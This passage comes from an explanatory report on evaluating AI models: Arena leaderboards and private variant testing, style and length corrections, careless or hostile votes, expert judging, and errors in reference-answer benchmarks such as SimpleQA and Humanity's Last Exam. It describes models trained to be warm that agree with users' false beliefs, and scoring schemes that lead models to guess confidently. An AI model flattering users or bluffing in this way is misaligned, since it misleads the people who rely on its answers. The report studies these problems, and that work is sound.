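The next dispute was over how many versions companies could try. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) counted 27 unnamed Meta models on Arena in the run-up to the Llama 4 release, and 10 from Google. The paper argued that companies could test many variants privately and publish only the best score, and that few developers knew they could do this. Several of its authors work at Cohere, which builds competing models and had also submitted them to Arena.

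Picking the highest of several scores rewards luck as well as quality. Singh and colleagues demonstrated this by entering the same model twice under different names. The two entries scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. They also simulated the gain from private testing, but their figures are inconsistent. In one part of the paper they report a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 variants, and in another about 50 points from testing 20.

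In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena objected that the simulated gain depended on an arbitrary assumption about how much the variants differed. It pointed out that the two scores for the identical model were within each other's margin of error. It estimated that luck would add only about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and that this gain would disappear as new votes came in. It also said that any developer could test variants privately, and that it published scores only for models the public could use.

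A rough calculation supports LMArena's estimate. With 3,000 votes in evenly matched battles, a rating has a standard error of about 6 points. The luckiest of 50 identical models would be rated about 2.25 standard errors too high, or 14 points. A 14-point advantage corresponds to a win rate of only about 52%. But in the software ranking described earlier, 22 points separated first place from fifteenth, so 14 points could move a model up several places.

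Fresh votes remove the part of a score due to luck, but not the effect of choosing a version that voters really prefer. *Feedback on Figure 7*, LMArena's technical note, makes the same distinction and describes such choices as legitimate, because a benchmark should help developers find their best model. But "best" here means most appealing to Arena's voters, which is not necessarily the most accurate. Willison had a different complaint about LMArena's first reply. He thought it ignored the incentive to submit dozens of models and publish only the best score.

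Singh and colleagues also raised the share of Arena conversations in a model's training data from 0% to 70%. The model's win rate on ArenaHard, a set of Arena-style prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but its performance on other tasks improved little. LMArena replied that ArenaHard has only 500 prompts and uses a model grader, so the result does not show a gain on Arena itself. Neither side measured whether private testing led companies to release less accurate models.

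### Training for warmth

*Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025) provides the best evidence that a pleasing manner can itself cause errors. The researchers took 1,617 real conversations with language models and made the models' answers warmer without changing the content. They then trained five models, including GPT-4o and two sizes of Llama, on the rewritten answers and tested them on medical questions, trivia, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

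The warm models gave wrong answers more often than the originals in all four areas, by 7.4 percentage points on average. The increase ranged from 4.9 points on trivia to 8.6 on medical questions, though the abstract gives a higher range of 10 to 30 points. When the user stated a false belief, the warm models' error rate was 11 points higher than the originals'. The gap was 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness, compared with 6.8 on the same questions without personal context.

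Training can damage a model in other ways, so Ibrahim and colleagues also trained two of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style. Those models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than before to 13 points lower. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and school maths, except for the smallest one on the knowledge test. A developer who relied on such tests could easily have missed the problem. Instructing a model to be warm, without training it, had a similar but weaker and less consistent effect.

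A kinder tone may change a medical answer because people often soften unwelcome facts to protect a relationship, and a model trained on human writing may associate warmth with softening facts. The experiment involved no votes, so it doesn't show that optimising for approval produces this kind of warmth. But a developer who adopts a warm style because users like it would run the same risk.

### When approval and accuracy part

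Whether following votes makes a model more or less accurate depends on how approval and accuracy vary together. Suppose a developer has 27 versions of a model, and both their ratings and their accuracy follow a bell curve. The version with the highest rating will be about two standard deviations above the average rating. If r is the correlation between rating and accuracy, then

expected accuracy of the winner = average accuracy + 2 × r × standard deviation of accuracy

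If the correlation between votes and accuracy is r = 0.3, the version with the most votes is on average 0.6 standard deviations more accurate than a typical version. Choosing the most accurate version directly would have gained two standard deviations. If r = −0.3, the version with the most votes is on average 0.6 standard deviations less accurate than a typical one. Training on votes is more complicated than picking from a list, but its effect on accuracy depends on the same correlation.

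Approval and accuracy are more likely to be positively correlated when raters can see the errors. Raters tended to prefer truthful answers in Sharma and colleagues' data, and OpenAI says that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Optimising for approval can therefore improve accuracy, and in Chandna and colleagues' replication a reward based on preferences made the model much more accurate. The correlation can turn negative when whatever pleases raters also causes mistakes, such as agreement with a user who is wrong or sympathy that makes the model less likely to correct one.

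The link between votes and accuracy can also weaken as a model improves. Optimising for votes should first remove the mistakes that people notice, leaving mainly those they overlook, so votes then become less related to accuracy. Arena later found that preference scores rose while most providers' factuality did not, and this might be one reason why.

Developers can limit the damage by rewarding correctness as well as approval. OpenAI says its training takes into account whether answers are correct, helpful and safe as well as whether users like them, and the GPT-4o update went wrong when the balance between these shifted. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness alone, the reading model chose the right answer more often, but its explanations were so unconvincing that evaluators tended to say they were unsure.

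## Can the votes themselves be made more accurate?

Developers who train models on votes, or release whichever version wins the most, build the voters' mistakes into their products. One possible fix is to adjust the ratings calculated from the votes, for instance to remove the advantage of longer answers. Another is to collect better judgements, from people who know more about the subject, take more time or have help.

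### Correcting for length

Arena's adjustment comes from AlpacaEval, an automatic test that ranks models without human voters. GPT-4 Turbo grades each model by comparing its answers to 805 prompts with those of a fixed baseline model. The grader favoured long answers, so a developer could raise a model's rank by making it wordier.

In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) measured how much the length of a model's answers affects its win rate. When they told the baseline model, a version of GPT-4 Turbo, to be as concise as possible, it won only 22.9% of comparisons with its own ordinary answers. When they told it to answer in as much detail as possible, it won 64.3%.

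They then fitted a statistical model that predicted the grader's choices from which model had written the answer, how difficult the prompt was, and how much longer the answer was than the baseline's. To get a corrected win rate, they set the length difference to zero and calculated what the grader would have chosen if both answers had been equally long. After the correction, the baseline's win rate ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6% under the same two instructions.

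Corrections can create new loopholes. Dubois and colleagues cut most of a GPT-4 model's answers to a few characters, leaving intact only those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The uncorrected win rate was 3.7%, but the first version of the length correction raised it to 25.9% because it attributed the cut answers' losses to their shortness. A safeguard reduced this to 12.2%.

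The correction also raised the ranking's correlation with Arena's from 0.94 to 0.98, where 1 means the same order, although with 38 models the improvement could be chance. Dubois and colleagues used Arena as their standard but acknowledged that its voters may pay more attention to surface features than to factuality. The higher correlation is therefore evidence of closer agreement with human votes, not of greater factual accuracy.

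### Style control on Arena

In August 2024, LMSYS's *Does style matter?* applied the same idea to human votes. In the ordinary Bradley–Terry model, the logarithm of the odds that A beats B is just the difference between their strengths, a − b. Style control adds four terms:

log odds that A beats B = (a − b) + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄

Each z is the difference between the two answers in one feature (length, headings, lists or bold text). Each γ is that feature's weight, estimated from the votes at the same time as the strengths. The published ratings use only the strengths, so they estimate how often A would beat B if the two answers had the same length and formatting.

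Twenty extra tokens matter more in a short answer than in a long one. LMSYS therefore divided the difference between the two answers' token counts by their sum. This gives about 0.02 for answers of 500 and 520 tokens (20/1,020) and 0.33 for answers of 20 and 40 tokens (20/60). LMSYS then put all four features on a common scale so that their weights could be compared.

Length had by far the largest weight, 0.249, followed by lists (0.031), headings (0.024) and bold text (0.019). At that weight, an answer one standard deviation longer than the other answer had 28% higher odds of winning, or a 56% win rate between equally strong models. When LMSYS left length out, the weight of lists rose to 0.111 and that of bold text to 0.056. Long answers tend to contain more lists and bold text, so these higher weights partly reflected length.

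After the correction, Grok-2-mini fell from 6th place to 18th and GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. As LMSYS warned, the regression cannot measure how much of a longer answer's advantage comes from quality, because explaining the reasoning can make an answer both longer and better.

### What formatting was worth in a French ranking

The most detailed recent test of style control comes from Compar:IA, an arena run by the French government. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) analysed 137,113 French-language votes on 116 models. It left out ties and measured only the text on the screen when the user voted. Zilinskas works for the platform.

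The table shows how much higher an answer's odds of winning were when it had one standard deviation more of a feature than its rival.

| Feature | Measured alone | With the other formatting features | With length and language as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | +27.0% | +19.0% | +11.0% |
| Headings | +22.3% | +9.1% | +6.8% |
| Lists | +16.8% | +6.6% | +1.7% |
| Emoji | +8.8% | +3.5% | +3.3% |
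| Code blocks | +4.8% | +0.8% | +2.4% |

(The last column uses the 127,092 votes for which every measurement was available. The figure for lists in that column and the +0.8% for code blocks could be chance.)

In an otherwise even contest, 19.0% higher odds mean a 54% win rate, and 11.0% higher odds mean 53%. The figure for bold text shrinks because answers with more bold text also tend to be longer and have more headings. Vocabulary variety, one of the language measures, had a stronger association with winning (+16.8%) than bold text did.

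In a separate comparison, bold text was associated with 30.1% higher odds of winning when users voted after a single question, but only 7.4% higher odds when they had asked at least one more. Perhaps people rely less on appearance once they have seen more of a model's work. But users choose whether to continue, so those who did may have differed in other ways.

Adjusting for formatting, length and language together moved 36 of the 116 models by ten ranks or more. GPT-5.3 rose 43 places and gpt-oss-120b fell 48. The public leaderboard's style control adjusts for length and formatting. On 27 July 2026, switching it on moved GPT-5.3 from 47th place to 1st and Mistral Medium from 2nd to 28th.

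Someone who already believes that GPT-5.3 is the better model will probably trust the adjusted ranking more. To check whether it deserved more trust, Zilinskas and colleagues compared the rankings with tests that don't involve votes. Their main comparison was the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. For the 38 models in both, the rank correlation fell from 0.717 with the raw ranking to 0.703 after adjusting for formatting and 0.635 after the full adjustment.

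The formatting-adjusted ranking also correlated less strongly with six narrower tests of subjects such as science, maths and programming. None of these differences was large enough to rule out chance, and neither GPT-5.3 nor Mistral Medium was among the 38 models. So the adjustment may have helped in some cases, but there is no sign that it made the ranking a better guide to capability overall.

### Why removing style doesn't add accuracy

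If voters choose an answer merely because its headings look professional, removing the effect of headings should improve the ranking. But a better model may also organise its answers better, and the adjustment would then lower its rating unfairly. On Compar:IA, models that used more formatting tended to have higher raw ratings (a correlation of 0.60), which could reflect either voter bias or better answers.

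If one model's answers are typically a standard deviation longer than its rivals', style control with LMSYS's 2024 weight for length would lower its rating by about 43 points relative to theirs (0.249 × 400 / ln 10). The model would lose those points whether the extra length was padding or an important exception to the rule the user had asked about.

Style control also has no term for whether a statement is true. If the right and wrong answers about the rental contract have the same length and formatting, every z is zero and the formula reduces to the ordinary Bradley–Terry model. A vote for the wrong answer then counts as much as it would without style control. If the wrong answer is longer, the adjustment discounts its win, but it would discount a win by a longer correct answer in the same way.

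Only an experiment could show how much of the association between formatting and votes is bias. Zilinskas and colleagues suggest that arenas show voters the same content with randomly chosen formatting. Until then, they recommend that arenas publish the raw and adjusted rankings side by side.

A similar experiment happened on Compar:IA. When a user typed a prompt that a model had already answered, the platform decided at random whether to generate a new answer, which appeared gradually, or reuse a stored one, which appeared all at once. *Worth the Wait?* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) identified 265 texts that voters had seen both ways. The same text won 57% of its decisive votes when it appeared gradually and 29% when it appeared all at once. Voters also called it incorrect more often when it appeared all at once.

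No adjustment based on the text could remove this effect, because the answers had the same length, formatting and vocabulary. A platform could avoid it by displaying both answers the same way. The result also casts doubt on asking voters which answer is more accurate, because their judgments of accuracy depended partly on how the text appeared on screen.

Another statistical correction concerns closely related models. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) found that when two versions of the same model were compared, the log odds of the stronger one winning were 1.37 times what the Bradley–Terry model predicts, so a predicted win rate of 55% becomes 57%. The difference matters to a company checking whether its new version beats the old one, but correcting for it barely changed the order of the leaderboard. The correction also improves the Bradley–Terry model's predictions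 of votes, not the accuracy of the votes themselves.

### Careless and hostile votes

Users may vote without judging the answers, either clicking at random to see the models' names or deliberately favoring a particular model. Zhao, Rush and Goyal, in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, simulated both using about 55,000 public Arena votes. They treated the original votes as correct, replaced some with bad ones, and examined how this affected the results for three small models.

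| Model | Original rank | With 10% random votes | With 10% hostile votes in its favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 21 | 21 | 17 |
| Llama-2-13B | 39 | 34 | 28 |
| Mistral-7B | 36 | 41 | 29 |

Random votes moved one model up five places and another down five, while hostile votes moved all three up. This difference is what one would expect. If a share r of votes is random and a model wins a share p of the others, its overall win rate is

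(1 − r) × p + r/2

With p = 60% and r = 10%, the win rate falls to 59%, and the model's lead shrinks from about 70 rating points to 63. Random votes therefore pull ratings closer together on average, without favouring any model. They can still reorder models with similar ratings by chance, especially models with few votes, and the three models together appeared in less than 10% of the comparisons. Collecting more votes would reduce the effect of chance, but it doesn't help against hostile votes if they keep arriving in the same proportion.

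Nobody knows what share of real votes is careless. The simulation shows what would happen if 10% were. With 1%, the largest change was two places in the ranking. To keep bad votes out, Arena uses bot checks, limits daily votes and compares votes with past voting patterns. Zhao, Rush and Goyal also suggest asking voters to explain their choice, which would discourage random clicking and make bad votes easier to identify.

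Filtering votes would make the ranking a better record of what honest voters prefer. But honest voters also overlook errors, and no filter could remove their mistakes without a separate way to check which answer was right.

### Two votes can decide first place

In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) asked how many votes they would have to delete to change which model ranked first. Trying every combination would take too long, so they estimated how strongly each vote affected the gap between two models, deleted the most influential votes and recalculated the ratings. Deleting two of 57,477 Arena votes was enough to change first place.

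The top two models were both versions of GPT-4. In each of the two deleted votes, one of them had lost to a far weaker model, ranked 43rd or 45th. Tamara Broderick, a co-author quoted in The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns*, suggested that the voters may have clicked the wrong button or not paid attention. The weaker models may also have given better answers on those two occasions. A model grader classified the votes as atypical, but that doesn't show they were wrong.

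The test looks for the worst case. Deleting two votes at random would almost never change the leader, and deleting two chosen votes did so here because the top two models were nearly tied. Huang and colleagues got a similar result for professional basketball, where deleting 17 of 109,892 games changed the top team. Basketball results are not in doubt, so a ranking can be this fragile even if every result in it is right. A buyer should treat the two leading models as tied, but can infer little from this fragility about how often voters choose a wrong answer.

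MT-bench, in which expert annotators compared answers to 80 carefully written questions, had the sturdiest ranking. Changing first place took 92 of its 3,355 votes, or 2.74%. Huang and colleagues suggest that the experts and the questions may explain the difference. But MT-bench covered only six models, and rankings are generally sturdier when the leaders are further apart, so the result doesn't prove that experts vote more accurately.

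### Do experts vote better?

*SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) is a version of Chatbot Arena for questions about scientific research. Two models receive the same excerpts from scientific papers and write answers with citations, and a researcher votes for the better answer. The platform began with 102 researchers, who had each published at least two peer-reviewed papers and completed an hour of training. It has since opened to the public and collected more than 20,000 votes.

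As a test of the votes, a second expert from a similar field judged 400 of the same pairs. The two experts agreed 82% of the time, ranging from 78% in the humanities and social sciences to 87% in healthcare. When experts judged a pair again after at least two weeks, they made the same choice 94% of the time. Three of the paper's authors also reviewed a sample of 150 votes from the public. They didn't know enough to judge 17 of them, and considered 9% of the remaining 133 wrong.

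The researchers' 82% agreement is similar to that of the graduate students who re-judged Arena battles, who agreed with each other 79% to 90% of the time. The two groups judged different questions, so this doesn't mean that the researchers were no better than the students, but it does show that agreement alone is a poor measure of expertise. Two experts can agree because they share a mistaken belief, or disagree because one values detail and the other wants a short answer.

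The reaction of SciArena's voters to citations is better evidence. In SciArena, citations that supported the answer raised its chance of winning (a weight of 0.155), and citations that were irrelevant or contradicted it lowered that chance by about as much (−0.154). In Search Arena, where the voters are general users, the weights were 0.29 for supporting citations and 0.27 for irrelevant ones. General users apparently rewarded both kinds, while SciArena's voters rewarded only supporting citations. But a model grader classified SciArena's citations, so some of the labels may be wrong.

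SciArena's voters also gave less weight to length (0.141, compared with about 0.25 on Chatbot Arena). This could be because they read more critically, or because SciArena removes bold text and bullet points and gives all answers a similar format, which leaves fewer superficial differences.

OpenAI also relies on expert comparisons in GDPval, a test based on tasks from real occupations. Professionals compare a model's work, such as a document or spreadsheet, with that of an experienced person in the same occupation, without knowing which is which. They are better able than a typical Arena user to notice a faulty calculation in a budget. But they still record a preference, and those who miss the error may prefer the budget that contains it.

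Arena Expert, a category Arena introduced in November 2025, ranks models on expert-level problems drawn from real work. Harder problems can reveal differences between models that easy ones don't, but the people who ask the questions and vote on the answers may not be experts. They often ask because they don't know the answer. A patient who pastes a pathology report into a chat, for example, may be unable to tell which of two interpretations is correct. If most voters are in that position, a category of difficult prompts could contain more undetected errors than the general ranking.

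### More time, a search engine or an AI critic

More time helps most when raters can check the answers. The graduate students who looked up facts gave the stronger model a bigger lead than Arena's users did. But on open questions, more time doesn't make raters agree. Zhao, Rush and Goyal gave four computer science students unlimited time to compare answers to questions such as how to improve the education system. The students judged reasoning, organisation and three other qualities separately. None of the 20 agreement scores was above 0.28, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

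Access to a search engine isn't enough either, because people have to suspect a statement is wrong before they check it. Hosking and colleagues told their crowdworkers to look facts up, but the workers still missed about four in five errors.

A language model could point out what to check. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness—Except When They Are Convincingly Wrong* (2023), Chenglei Si and others gave people either Wikipedia passages or ChatGPT explanations to help them check claims. The explanations took less time to read than the passages, but people relied on them too much when they were wrong, so the passages were safer in those cases.

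In 2024, OpenAI trained a model called CriticGPT to find mistakes in code written by ChatGPT. People inserted bugs into programs, and OpenAI rewarded the model for critiques that identified them. The critiques helped reviewers find more bugs, but some described problems that didn't exist. Reviewers who worked with the model reported fewer of these than the model did alone.

False alarms matter more when most answers are right. Suppose 10 of 100 programs contain a bug, and a critic flags 8 of them but also flags 9 of the 90 correct programs. More than half of its 17 warnings are then false. Voters who check each warning will catch eight bugs they might have missed, but if they believe the critic without checking, they will also reject nine correct programs.

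### What careful votes cost

Arena's voters work for free, while careful judges usually need to be paid. Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers typically earned a little over £13 an hour. At that rate, checking a pair of answers for five minutes costs about £1.10. A specialist charging £100 an hour would cost about £8.30 per pair. Training adds to the cost, and SciArena's first group spent 102 hours on it before voting.

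Careful votes can still be worth collecting, because a ranking needs fewer of them. In the earlier example, model A is right and model B wrong on one prompt in ten, and voters split evenly on the rest. Again, seven in ten of the voters who don't notice the error prefer the wrong answer.

| Share of voters who notice the error | A's share of all votes | Votes needed to distinguish A's lead from a tie |
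|---|---|---|
| 30% | 50.1% | about 960,000 |
| 60% | 52.2% | about 2,000 |

If experts with a search engine noticed six in ten errors instead of three, 2,000 of their votes would be as informative about A's lead as 960,000 ordinary ones. At five minutes each, the 2,000 votes would take 167 hours and cost about £2,200 at crowdworkers' rates or £16,700 at the specialist's. Much of that money would be spent on the nine in ten prompts where both models are equally correct. The next model would need a new round of votes, in which other experts would recheck the same facts.

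## How are questions with verified answers written and scored?

A reference answer, settled and checked in advance, lets test makers score models without a new round of votes. Once they have established who won an award in 2010, they can mark any number of models on that question with little extra work. The main difficulty is finding questions whose answers are certain enough.

### From a draft to a reference answer

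*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI made SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. One question is "Who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010?", with the reference answer Michio Sugeno. Without the year, it would have several right answers. Each question had to have only one, so the question writers asked "which city" or "which company" instead of "where". The answer also had to stay the same over time, so a question about a character's partner in a television series, for example, had to name the season.

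The writer supplied a link to a web page that supported the answer. A second person then answered the question without seeing the writer's answer. OpenAI kept the question only if the two answers matched and the sources came from at least two websites. Answering independently is a stricter check than reviewing, because a reviewer may accept a plausible answer without checking further. But two people can still make the same mistake. Wikipedia was a source for about 3,500 of the questions, so both people may often have read the same page.

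OpenAI also wanted the questions to be difficult, so the writer saw four answers from OpenAI's own models and had to start again if none was wrong.

As a final check, a third person answered 1,000 of the finished questions, and 56 of the answers didn't match the reference. Wei and colleagues traced 15 of these mismatches to mistakes by the model grader and 13 to mistakes by the third person. The other 28 came from faulty questions, about 3% of the sample. In one case, two reputable websites gave different dates for Richard Nixon's retirement from the naval reserve. In another, John Lennon's psychedelic Rolls-Royce had appeared at the same exhibition in two different years. The true error rate is probably somewhat higher, because this check could not find a mistake that all three people had made.

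### Cleaning up SimpleQA

Haas, Yona and colleagues at Google later cut the set to 1,000 questions in *SimpleQA Verified* (2025). They found that 119 of the original questions asked when various Colombian municipalities were founded. They removed questions that shared a source or closely resembled each other, and those whose source websites restrict how AI companies use their pages. After they balanced the topics and types of answer, 1,218 questions remained. These steps had little to do with whether the answers were right.

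Haas and colleagues then compared the sources for each remaining question and removed 145 (12%) that were ambiguous or had conflicting answers. That share is four times OpenAI's estimate of 3%. They may have been stricter, but their selection method could also have raised the figure. When they chose between similar questions, they preferred those that three leading models had all got wrong. Such questions tend to be harder, but they are also more likely to have a wrong reference answer, because a model that answers correctly is marked wrong when the reference answer is wrong.

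Haas and colleagues also changed how the grader treats numbers. OpenAI's grader required a number to match the reference answer to its last significant digit, so it marked a model wrong for putting the number of visitors to Edinburgh Castle in 2018 at 2,111,532 when the reference answer was 2,111,578. Haas and colleagues gave each numerical answer an accepted range. Small counts still had to be exact, but medium-sized quantities could be off by about 1% either way and very large ones by 5%. This change alone raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 56.5 to 58.4 on the same 1,073 questions.

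In September 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro led the finished test with an F-score of 55.6, ahead of GPT-5 with 52.3. The F-score takes abstention into account. With web search, models answer nearly every question correctly, so the test measures only what a model can recall.

### Questions for experts

Other tests use questions that a layperson with a search engine would struggle to answer. GPQA consists of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. According to *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), experts in those fields wrote and validated the questions, which are meant to require reasoning rather than a web search.

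Multiple-choice answers are easy to mark, but a model can gain marks by guessing. If it answers a fraction p of the questions correctly without guessing and picks at random among k options on the rest, its expected score is p + (1 − p)/k. With four options, a model that answers half the questions correctly without guessing would score 62.5% on average.

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) limited this problem by making only 24% of its 2,500 questions multiple-choice, with at least five options each. The rest require a short, exact answer. Nearly 1,000 specialists contributed questions and wrote a detailed solution for each. One question asks how many paired tendons a particular small bone in a hummingbird supports. The organisers offered $500,000 in prizes and made contributors of accepted questions co-authors of the paper.

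Before submitting a question, contributors had to try it on several leading models. The organisers rejected questions that the models answered correctly. They logged more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions went on to reviewers with graduate degrees. After two rounds of review, the organisers published 2,500 questions and kept a separate set private.

The private set helps to detect memorisation. A model that does much better on the published questions than on comparable private ones was probably trained on the published ones. However, outsiders cannot check the reference answers to private questions. The audits of Humanity's Last Exam described below cover only the published questions.

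### Answers with and without web access

*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) tests factuality in four ways. FACTS Parametric uses short questions models must answer from memory, and FACTS Search uses questions whose answers they can look up. Of the other two parts, one uses questions about images and the other requires long answers based on a supplied document. The overall score is the average of the four scores.

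The 2,104 Parametric questions reflect what people look up, such as the hometown of the musician Kevin Abstract. Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed the answers using a search engine. The researchers kept questions whose answers were supported by Wikipedia and that none of five openly available models could answer from memory. Three people then checked each answer. Unlike the second person in OpenAI's procedure, they saw the proposed answer, which may have made them more willing to accept it. The selection also favours questions that Gemini could answer with a search engine, which could give Google's models an advantage.

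Most of the 1,884 Search questions take several steps. One requires a model to identify three Olympic boxers and add up their years of birth, which comes to 5,821. Three people had to agree that each answer was correct, was the only possible answer, and was unlikely to change within five years. Every model used the same search engine, so none had the advantage of a better one. About half the questions in each part are private, and the platform Kaggle runs all the tests.

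The table shows some of the scores from the launch in December 2025. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have all released newer models since.

| Model | Parametric (from memory) | Search (with web access) | Overall FACTS score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4% | 83.8% | 68.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.2% | 63.9% | 62.1 |
| GPT-5 | 55.8% | 77.7% | 61.8 |
| Grok 4 | 58.6% | 75.3% | 53.6 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 30.6% | 73.2% | 51.3 |
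| GPT-5 mini | 16.0% | 67.9% | 45.9 |

GPT-5 mini could answer few questions from memory but about two thirds with a search engine. The two parts use different questions, so the 52-point difference doesn't measure the effect of search alone, though it suggests that a small model can be accurate if it can look things up. The overall score can hide such differences. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 are almost level overall, but GPT-5 is 14 points ahead with web access and 7 points behind without it. The Search column is therefore more useful than the overall score to a company whose staff will use a model with web search.

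### What a wrong reference answer does to a score

If a reference answer is wrong, a model loses a mark for giving the true answer and gains one for making the same mistake as the question's author. Let a be the share of questions that a model truly answers correctly, e the share of questions with a wrong reference answer, and m the probability that the model's answer matches a wrong reference answer. Assume the model is equally accurate whether or not the reference answer is right.

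Questions with a correct reference answer make up a share 1 − e of the test, and the model earns marks on a share a of those. Questions with a wrong one make up the remaining share e, and the model earns marks on a share m of those. Adding the two gives

observed accuracy = a(1 − e) + me

With a = 0.98, e = 0.05 and m = 0, the score is 0.98 × 0.95 = 93.1%. The model appears to get about seven questions in a hundred wrong when it really gets two wrong, and even a perfect model would score only 95%.

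If e and m are the same for every model, wrong reference answers shrink the differences between models but don't change their ranking. The ranking can change if m varies, for instance because one model has memorised the published answers, including the wrong ones. Suppose a second model has a true accuracy of 96% but matches wrong reference answers 60% of the time. It scores 94.2% (0.96 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.05) and ranks above the first model, despite making twice as many real mistakes.

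### Errors in Humanity's Last Exam

FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, audited 321 chemistry and biology questions from Humanity's Last Exam. Ríos (2025), in *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam*, reports that published research directly contradicted about 30% of the reference answers and supported about 50%. The other 20% depended on interpretation. According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, the exam's reviewers had spent only a few minutes on each question and didn't have to fully check its accuracy.

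FutureHouse relied partly on its own search agent, and published research can also be wrong, so its 30% estimate is uncertain. The exam's organisers ran their own check and got 18%, which is still six times OpenAI's estimated error rate for SimpleQA.

For *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) had experts and models check all 2,500 questions. They approved 668 unchanged, revised and approved 1,143, and marked 689 as uncertain. Not all of the other 73% had wrong answers, because some revisions corrected only the written solution, which doesn't affect a model's score, and others fixed notation. For many of the uncertain questions, the team lacked the expertise to decide.

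One of the errors concerned speculative decoding, in which one model drafts text and another accepts or rejects each piece. The question was how often the second model would accept the draft if both models were identical. The reference answer was less than 100% of the time, because of small rounding differences in the hardware. Zhai and colleagues changed it to exactly 100%, which is correct in theory. An engineer could defend the original answer for real hardware, which suggests that the question should have specified theory or real hardware.

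Correcting the questions raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 33.4% to 43.3% across all the text-only questions, and from 14.4% to 52.5% on those whose wording or reference answer had changed. Since only the changed questions could affect the total, these gains imply that the changed questions made up about 26% of the text-only set (the overall gain of 9.95 percentage points divided by their gain of 38.04).

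Zhai and colleagues list scores from before and after the corrections for seven models. The errors had made all seven look weaker than they were, but the corrections didn't change their order. Gemini 3 Pro stayed first, rising from 40.4% to 48.2%, and Claude Opus 4.6 stayed second, rising from 39.0% to 46.8%.

After the corrections, GPT-5.2 scored 52% on the changed questions and about 40% on the others (by the same arithmetic). Some of the changed questions were probably easy and had seemed hard only because the reference answer was wrong. But Zhai and colleagues also used models' answers as evidence when they revised the questions, so some of the new reference answers may have moved towards what models tend to say, even though experts made the final decisions.

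### Why difficult tests collect errors

Accepting only questions that models get wrong makes errors more common in the final set. This filter removes a sound question when a model answers it correctly. If the reference answer is wrong, a correct answer from the model is marked wrong and the question stays in. As models improve, the filter removes more of the sound questions but hardly any of the faulty ones.

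The exam's figures give an idea of how strong this effect can be. Suppose 3% of the 70,000 attempts had a wrong reference answer, the same rate as in SimpleQA, and the models never matched one. All 2,100 would then have reached the reviewers, making up 16% of the 13,000 questions they received. This is only an illustration, because some contributors probably tried several versions of the same question. But it shows that even careful authors can produce a test with many wrong answers if the reviewers don't catch them.

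Other difficult tests have had similar problems. In June 2026 the research organisation Epoch AI published a corrected version of FrontierMath, its collection of advanced maths problems. The update addressed errors in 42% of the problems.

Programming tests can go wrong in the same way, although they usually run a program instead of comparing it with a reference answer. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming tasks. At least 59.4% of them had tests that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI had picked problems that models often failed, so the rate across the whole set could be much lower, but it would still be about 16% even if every other problem were sound.

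Models can help find such mistakes. Zhai and colleagues found that models tended to be more confident in answers marked wrong when the question or its reference answer contained an error. Test writers could therefore start by rechecking the questions where several models confidently give the same answer and it is marked wrong. A person would still have to decide whether that answer or the reference answer is right, because several models can make the same mistake.

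### Why plain accuracy rewards guessing

Even with perfect reference answers, test designers have to decide how to score "I don't know". Most tests give it the same mark as a wrong answer. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this encourages models to make things up.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" describes a test in which an openly available model was asked for Adam Kalai's birthday and told to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong. A random date has a 1 in 365 chance of being right, so if only correct answers earn marks, a guess earns 1/365 of a mark on average and an abstention earns nothing. A model therefore maximises its expected score by always guessing, however unsure it is.

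Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten popular tests and found that nine, including GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam, gave no credit for declining to answer. The tenth gave partial credit but could still rank an abstention below an answer containing false statements. Developers who select and train models for high scores on such tests will tend to produce models that guess. Kalai and colleagues think a separate test of abstention would do little to change this as long as the tests developers care about most still reward guessing.

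Kalai and colleagues base this argument on incentives and didn't test it by training models under different marking schemes. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) offers some support. It reports that training models with rewards only for right answers often makes their stated confidence less reliable and can increase false answers in other subjects. Adding a penalty for misplaced confidence improved both accuracy and the reliability of the stated confidence.

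Kalai and colleagues also argue that scoring is not the only cause of false answers, because models would make mistakes before anyone optimised them for tests. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, they expect a newly trained model to get at least a fifth of questions about birthdays wrong. Changing the scoring would give developers a reason to teach the model to admit when it doesn't know a fact, though it would not supply the missing facts.

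### A penalty for wrong answers

Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model a confidence threshold, t. A right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points.

To see why this works, suppose the model has a probability p of being right. If it answers, its expected score is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)
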